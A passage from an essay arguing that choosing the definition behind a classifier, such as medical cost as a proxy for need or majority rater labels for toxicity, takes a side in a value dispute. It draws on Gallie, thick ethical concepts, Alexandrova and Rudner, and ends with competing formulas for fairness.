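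When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the majority of participants' judgments for over 80% of them. This is weak evidence, because the rubrics came from discussions of those same pictures. Participants disagreed on 33% of the pictures, and the researchers left highly contested criteria out of the rubrics, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that leaving these out could reproduce the dominant view. An auditor who uses such a rubric compares the classifier with what a small group mostly agreed on, and may miss what matters to a minority in the same community.

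Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new pictures. Its verdicts matched a researcher's for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. But the researcher rejected most of the pictures, and a grader that rejected every picture would have agreed with the researcher at least as often for five of the six objects. For instance, the researcher rejected all 50 pictures of the racing boat, while GPT-4o accepted 17% of them. GPT-4o could tell whether a cane was white, but agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time about whether braille was valid.

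Workshops take time, so an auditor might have a language model draft a definition instead. Agarwal and colleagues compared two ways to do this. In one, the model worked from a single set of instructions. In the other, several copies of the model reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts and criticized successive drafts. One human expert assessed the definitions of hate-based rhetoric, and another assessed those of digital empathy. Each spent about 15 hours.

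The more elaborate process didn't produce clearly better definitions. For digital empathy, the simple version scored 4 out of 5 for clarity and the elaborate one scored 1. The elaborate version left a record of its sources and discussions, which an auditor could inspect. The drafts also had faults that would affect labels. One defined target groups by a list of protected characteristics, then left some of those characteristics out of the labeling categories. A definition of emotional support relied on spotting words such as "listen" and "understand". Both experts were among the paper's authors, and the study did not test whether the drafts lead to better labels.

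The study does offer a useful way to compare two definitions. The researchers labeled the same texts under each one and measured how well one set of labels predicted the other:

recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty that remains after seeing the other labels / uncertainty before seeing them).

A score of 1 means one set of labels fully determines the other, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.124 to 0.317 for digital empathy. Even at the highest score, the labels from one definition removed only about half of the uncertainty about the other's. A low score shows that two definitions divide the texts differently, but not which is better.

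### Disputes over the second definition

An auditor can compare a classifier's definition with a second one, but people can dispute the second one too. Sensitivity analysis doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes that every case has a correct label, even if nobody knows it. For the joke that groups A and B disagree about, an auditor has to decide which group's judgment counts as correct before saying what share of the labels might be wrong.

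Multi-target multiplicity lets an auditor consider several targets at once, but the auditor still has to decide which ones to include. Adding a target can never reduce the number of people whose selection depends on the weights, because giving the new target a weight of zero reproduces every earlier weighting. The hospital analysis did not include how much each patient would benefit from the program. Ranking by benefit gave a very different list in the Washington State study, so adding benefit to the three targets in the hospital data would probably push the share of patients selected under every weighting below half. An auditor can therefore make a classifier look less controversial by considering fewer targets, so auditors should explain which ones they left out and why.

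## Does choosing a definition mean taking a side?

An auditor can show that two definitions sort people differently, but somebody still has to choose one. The table compares how that choice was made in the six cases.

| Case | Where the definition enters | Main fault | Who chose | Whom it affects | Can it change locally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health need | Medical spending as the label | Proxy error, with a dispute about need behind it | The software's maker | Patients who might get a place in the program | Partly: a hospital can move the threshold, but the maker sets the label |
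| Danger to the public | Rearrest as the label, and lists of violent offenses | Proxy error and a dispute | Tool developers, courts and officials | Defendants, and people they might harm | Partly: courts can edit the lists and limit how judges use scores |
| Toxic language | Raters, their instructions and the threshold | Mostly a dispute | Jigsaw | People who write and read comments | Only the threshold |
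| Good writing | A reference collection, or a prompt about school use | Proxy error and a dispute | AI developers | Writers whose pages the filter drops, and users of the model | Not once the model is trained |
| Harmful chatbot answers | Raters, their instructions or a written policy | Mostly a dispute | AI companies and, with newer tools, app operators | Chatbot users | Yes, if the classifier reads a policy and follows it |
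| Political bias | The grader, its instructions and the choice of questions | Mostly a dispute | AI companies, officials and researchers | Chatbot users and companies that sell to the government | Yes, where the test is public |

In all six cases, a few people chose a definition that affected many others, who usually didn't know that anyone had made a choice. Better records would help more in some cases than in others. Blood tests exposed the fault in the hospital's cost label, but toxicity has no comparable measure. The cases also differ in how easily people can avoid the system, since someone who dislikes a forum's filter can post elsewhere but a defendant can't choose another court.

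### The argument in five steps

The case for saying that whoever chooses a definition takes a side goes like this:

1. A classifier needs a rule that settles every case it receives.
2. The data do not select the rule.
3. The rival rules rest on different values.
4. The rival rules favor different people.
5. So using one rule for everyone settles the dispute in practice for the people subject to it.

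"Taking a side" here refers to the effect of a choice, not the intention behind it. The team that sorted car-loan applicants never explicitly discussed the ethics of its target, but the target would still have helped some borrowers and not others. The argument also does not imply that all sides are equally good.

A classifier can't get around Step 1 by declining to decide. A platform could send every disputed joke to a moderator, but the joke is either visible or hidden while it waits, and the moderator needs a rule too. It would work better to let readers set their own filters, so that members of group A see the joke and members of group B don't. But this avoids a single rule only where people can have different results. Two applicants can't both get the last place in a nursing program, and members of group B may also object to other people reading the joke.

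Step 2 holds only for definitions that are still defensible once the facts are known. In the invented example with ten raters, two classifiers matched their own labels perfectly and contradicted each other on every joke, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them. But data can still rule a definition out. The hospital's records counted heavily against cost as a measure of need, because nearly everyone agrees that need has something to do with illness.

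Step 3 needs the most support, since people also disagree because they are careless, badly informed or talking about different things.

### Contests without a judge

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in a game like skittles. One team specializes in speed, another in direction, and others in height, swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and supporters disagree about what playing best means. Everybody can agree that the team with the largest and loudest following at any moment is the "effective" champion, but supporters of the other teams still call their own team the champions and try to win people over. In Gallie's view, people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way.

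Gallie sets seven conditions for such a concept. It must express approval of some achievement. That achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and it must be able to change in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word, and understand something of their reasons. A dispute could meet these five conditions even if people were just using one word for different things, so Gallie adds two more. All sides must accept the authority of the same original example, such as the long tradition of democratic revolts, and their competition must plausibly help to develop what that example achieved.

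Toxicity meets some of these conditions. It has parts that people can rank differently, such as rudeness, attacks on identity and driving people away, and new insults keep appearing. But the word expresses disapproval, and toxicity has no original example that everybody accepts as authoritative. The political theorist Michael Freeden has answered the first difficulty by pointing out that people can contest words for bad things just as deeply. The lack of an accepted original example is still a problem, so a strict reader of Gallie might conclude that toxicity is merely a confused idea.

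Other critics doubt that the people in such disputes share a concept. If each group uses "toxic" to mean "offensive to us", groups A and B are not contradicting each other. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a concept from the different *conceptions* people have of it. A father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly appeals to the concept of fairness and leaves them to work out what it requires. If a child later convinces him that something he thought fair was unfair, his instruction hasn't changed. A company that asks raters for their own sense of toxicity does something similar, while a company that issues detailed guidelines lays down one conception. But in both cases, a classifier with a single output and threshold applies one conception.

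Some critics also find it odd to call something a contest if nobody can win it. The complaint is fair, but step 3 requires only that people now dispute a rule because of their values. It would still hold if they all agreed in fifty years, or if the word failed some of the seven conditions.

Gallie also holds that some uses of a contested concept are more reasonable than others, even though no general principle identifies the best one. A team's fine performance can give a wavering supporter of another team good reason to switch, and it can impress rival supporters who stay loyal. Suppose members of group A learn that pupils have been using the joke to taunt children from group B. One member might reasonably start calling it toxic. Another might still find it acceptable but admit that the case against it is stronger than they had thought.

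In Gallie's imaginary championship, a team is the effective champion only while it has majority support. A majority label also reflects which side had more supporters, but a classifier trained on it keeps applying that result even after opinions change, so the winners no longer have to persuade anyone. Gallie considers the worry that people who realize a dispute is endless may decide to "cut the cackle" and suppress their opponents. He replies that people inclined to do this want quick victories anyway. A comment filter can give one side a quick victory without any ill will, because its developers may not know about the dispute.

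### Facts and values in the same word

"Rude" and "cruel" describe an action and judge it at the same time. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, Bernard Williams's term, and contrast them with *thin* ones such as "good" and "wrong". If the description can be separated from the judgment, a developer could perhaps build a classifier for the description and leave the judgment to others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the debate over whether the description and the evaluation in such concepts can be separated. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn hold that they can. "Selfish", for example, could combine disapproval with a description of someone who puts their own interests first. Blackburn argues that critics need to separate the two. To object when men call adult women "cute", a critic has to distinguish the infantile, unthreatening appearance from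 the admiration for it.

Williams and Hilary Putnam hold that the parts can't be separated. John McDowell gave the best-known argument for this view. If a factual description picked out exactly the cruel acts, an outsider could learn to apply the word "cruel" to new cases without understanding why anyone condemns cruelty. That seems impossible, because nobody can say what all cruel acts have in common without relying on the idea of cruelty.

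A text classifier resembles McDowell's outsider in that it makes no moral judgment, yet it can often predict which new comments people will call toxic. This is weak evidence that a factual pattern connects those comments, because the classifier was trained on judgments from people who understood the point of the word, and it can make mistakes they would not. For example, Perspective gave a high score to "I am a gay man", which is the kind of mistake one would expect from an outsider.

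McDowell's argument also leaves room for a more careful way to separate description from judgment. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that calling a distribution "distributively just" means roughly that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties that make distributions good. Even with the two separated this way, nobody can tell which distributions are just without judging which properties make them good. A developer who accepted this analysis would still need values to complete the definition.

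Philippa Foot thought that the facts alone could justify using some words that condemn. A remark is rude if it causes offense by indicating a lack of respect, and calling it rude condemns it. Opponents point to words like "lewd", because someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad about it. Even if Foot is right about "rude", a platform that hides rude comments has decided that rudeness is bad enough to justify hiding them. Step 3 therefore doesn't depend on who is right, because values come in either when the developer completes the description or when the platform acts on it.

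The debate also reveals a problem with the forms raters fill in. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" don't want to say either that Isolde is chaste or that she isn't. A rater who regards "toxic" as an excuse for suppressing blunt speech is in the same position. If the form offers only "toxic" and "not toxic", the dataset will record this person's answer to a question they think nobody should ask.

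### Value-laden claims in science

Scientists face a similar problem when they study well-being. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation a *mixed claim* if defining at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Some psychologists define well-being as having more positive than negative emotions, others as being satisfied with one's life, and others as flourishing. The choice of definition can change the result, as when Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. "Toxic comments are more common under articles about politics" would also be a mixed claim.

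The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep such judgments out of science, and one way is to make claims conditional. A researcher would say "if well-being means life satisfaction, then income improves it" and take no position on what well-being is. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose the definition after the "if". Members of the same community disagree about well-being, and nobody can test every conception that philosophers and religions have proposed. She also opposes leaving the choice to moral philosophers, because value questions come up throughout a study and scientists learn about values from their research. Divorce researchers, for instance, have come to see divorce as a chance for personal growth as well as a loss.

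Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends the conditional approach. He argues that researchers could keep their own values out by using the definition that most people in a community accept, or by reporting how many accept each one. They could also pick a definition because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers who chose the definitions would be doing their job badly if they ignored what scientists had learned. He adds that defining terms might count as work scientists do before science begins, depending on what one means by "science".

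Peters has a good case about research reports. A soft label is close to what he proposes. Researchers can report that "if toxic means what most raters say it means, this joke is toxic" without taking a side. But a platform can't hide a comment conditionally. If it hides the joke, it applies the majority's definition to everyone. That overrules the people who disagreed with the majority, even if the staff kept their own values out of the decision.

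Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims. Researchers should state the values behind their definitions, then check whether their finding holds under all the definitions in dispute. If it doesn't, they should put the choice to a public discussion that includes experts and the people affected. For classifiers, the second rule could settle some cases, such as the patients in the hospital data who qualified under every weighting of the three targets.

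Alexandrova models the third rule on a British consultation between 2010 and 2012, in which the Office for National Statistics published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing. The final measure combined subjective items such as life satisfaction with objective ones such as life expectancy. A statistics office can settle much disagreement by adding items to a list, but a forum must either hide a joke or leave it up. Alexandrova acknowledges that public deliberation is expensive and may not work, though she thinks it would be wrong not to try.

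### The value judgment in a threshold

Even people who agree on a definition may want different thresholds. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison requires stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

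Suppose two moderators agree on what a threat is and that a certain comment has a 50% chance of being one. The first thinks that wrongly hiding a comment is three times as bad as leaving a threat up. By the formula in the first section, the first should hide comments only when the chance is above 75%. The second thinks that leaving a threat up is four times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment, and so should hide comments when the chance is above 20%. The second moderator hides the comment and the first leaves it up, although they agree about the concept and the evidence.

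One reply is that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability of 50% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 50%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. This answer is not entirely convincing, since people can offer an estimate without treating it as settled. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses.

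Which of them is right makes little difference once a classifier is in use. If the developer supplies only a score, whoever acts on it has to set the threshold, as Perspective's users did.

### Who gains and who can leave

The hospital case clearly supports step 4, since changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. But the people a definition favors don't always form a demographic group, and demographics explained little of the raters' disagreement about offensive texts. A strict definition of toxicity may favor people who dislike blunt argument over people who enjoy it, and every demographic group includes both.

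People can also gain from a definition they reject. Someone who thinks a filter is too strict may still enjoy the quieter discussion it produces. Most of the patients who lost a place because of the cost label had probably never heard of it, so they had no opinion about it.

How strongly step 5 applies depends on what else affects the decision and whether people can leave. In Multnomah County, judges don't see the violence flag, so its definition decides nothing for defendants there. In a court that relied on the flag, the definition could help determine who stays in jail. Individual writers wouldn't notice how a training-data filter classifies their work, but the filter can make a language model worse at understanding how millions of people write. Choosing a definition takes a side to the extent that it changes what happens to people who can't easily avoid it.

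### Objections

A developer who picks a better definition to correct a proxy error isn't taking a side. If both sides already thought that illness mattered and cost didn't, a hospital that replaces cost with a measure of illness does not favor either side's view of need. Disputes over values are less clear. If there is a moral truth about the joke and group B knows it, a platform that hides the joke has taken the right side, but it still owes group A a reason for imposing a rule that group A rejects.

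Renaming a score doesn't change which comments disappear, though it can change what the developer claims to measure. A developer might reply that the name is only a technical term, like "work" in physics. If Jigsaw had called its output "Score 7" and published exactly how it was calculated, it would have made no claim about toxicity. That would have been more honest, and it might have discouraged researchers from using the score to measure incivility in Congress.

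The comparison with law is harder to answer. Every legal system applies uniform rules to questions people dispute. A voting age of 18 excludes some thoughtful 17-year-olds, and people disagree about the right age partly because their values differ. But few would want each polling station to decide who is mature enough to vote. With a uniform rule, people know in advance whether they qualify, and they are protected from officials who would apply a stricter standard to people they dislike. By the same reasoning, one published definition of a threat may be fairer than relying on each moderator's instincts.

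This is a good argument for having a single rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is neutral. Legislators take sides too, but they have to do it in public. They publish the text, voters can remove them, and courts hear arguments about what the words cover. Some classifiers come close to this. Arizona's list of violent offenses is public, and the state's supreme court changes it by published order. But Jigsaw never documented who rated the comments that Perspective learned from. The comparison with legislators supports uniform definitions that people can read and change, and gives much less support to a definition that exists only in a set of labels.

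Appeals can keep a dispute open after a classifier has made its decision, but most are about whether the classifier applied its definition correctly. If the joke's author appeals and a reviewer uses the same guidelines, the result will probably be the same. An appeal reopens the dispute over the definition only if the reviewer can change the guidelines, as a higher court can change how lower courts read a law. People also can't appeal decisions they don't know about, so a patient who never hears about the nursing program can't complain about missing it. Jacobs and Wallach note that school districts have used disputed effectiveness scores to decide whether teachers keep their jobs, often without letting them contest the decision.

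### One definition or many

If a single definition takes a side, letting each community write its own might seem fairer. Suppose one town has 800 members of group A and 200 of group B, and another has 100 of A and 400 of B. Everyone in group A wants to allow the joke, and everyone in group B wants to hide it. If both towns vote together, the joke is allowed, 900 to 600, and 600 people live under a rule they reject. If each town votes separately, the first allows the joke and the second hides it, and that number falls to 300.

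Halving the number of people who lose the vote is a gain, but the 200 members of group B in the first town are no better off, and they could be worse off if the vote is about something more serious than a joke. Suppose most people in the first town want to hide every post about B's religious festivals, but most people in the two towns together don't. A common rule would protect group B from its neighbors' prejudice, and a local one wouldn't. Similarly, most raters in one cultural zone found the post congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality harmful, while most in another did not. Gay people in the second zone might well prefer the first zone's definition.

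Neither approach is better for every concept. A common minimum with local additions seems reasonable for comment filters, so that every forum has to remove threats but each can decide what to do about swearing. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the minimum, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the joke. Local definitions are less useful when people can't choose which locality's definition applies to them. States define violent offenses differently, and the list that applies to a defendant depends on where the police made the arrest.

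### Rival definitions of fairness

An auditor who asks only whether a classifier is fair may still face this kind of dispute. According to Jacobs and Wallach, fairness is itself an essentially contested concept, and the formulas for measuring it express different conceptions of it. One example is the disagreement over the COMPAS risk tool. Another is the choice between *group fairness*, which requires similar treatment of different groups, and *individual fairness*, which requires similar treatment of similar people. A classifier can satisfy a formula for group fairness and still harm individual members of the groups. Calculation can't settle how much those individual harms should count, because that is a question about values.

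Individual fairness also requires a definition of "similar". Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who introduced the contrast, suggested that auditors could use the best available measure "as agreed upon by society." Later researchers proposed choosing people by their "true quality" for a task, and assumed that a classifier could measure it accurately. Jacobs and Wallach object that people disagree about what similarity and quality mean. They add that many ideas of fairness involve justice, including whether a procedure was just and whether it makes up for past wrongs. A formula that only compares numbers between groups omits much of this.

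Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, find that researchers often decide case by case which kind of fairness to measure, since they have no generally accepted definition and many of the measures conflict. Their own framework makes the choices explicit. An evaluator has to specify a benefit or harm b, a morally decisive factor d that can justify unequal treatment, and a morally arbitrary factor s that can't. A system is fair if, for every level of d and any two groups s and s′,

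F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d),

where F is the distribution of the benefit or harm. In other words, people who are alike in the factor that matters should have the same prospects whatever group they belong to.

For the hospital software, b could be automatic identification for the nursing program and s could be race. If d is predicted cost, the software passes, because the hospital treated everyone with the same score alike. If d is the number of chronic illnesses, it fails, because equally ill Black patients had lower costs and so tended to get lower scores. If d is how much a patient would gain from the program, we can't tell from the 2019 study whether it passes. Three auditors could therefore apply the same formula to the same software and reach three different conclusions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle what should count as d or s, but the auditors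 can use it to see exactly where they disagree.

The groups also need definitions. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the meanings of race and gender vary between cultures and over time, and they recommend asking people how they identify. The hospital study could follow this advice because its patients had reported their own race. An auditor without such records might infer race from names or addresses, but that requires a second classifier with its own definition of who belongs to which group.
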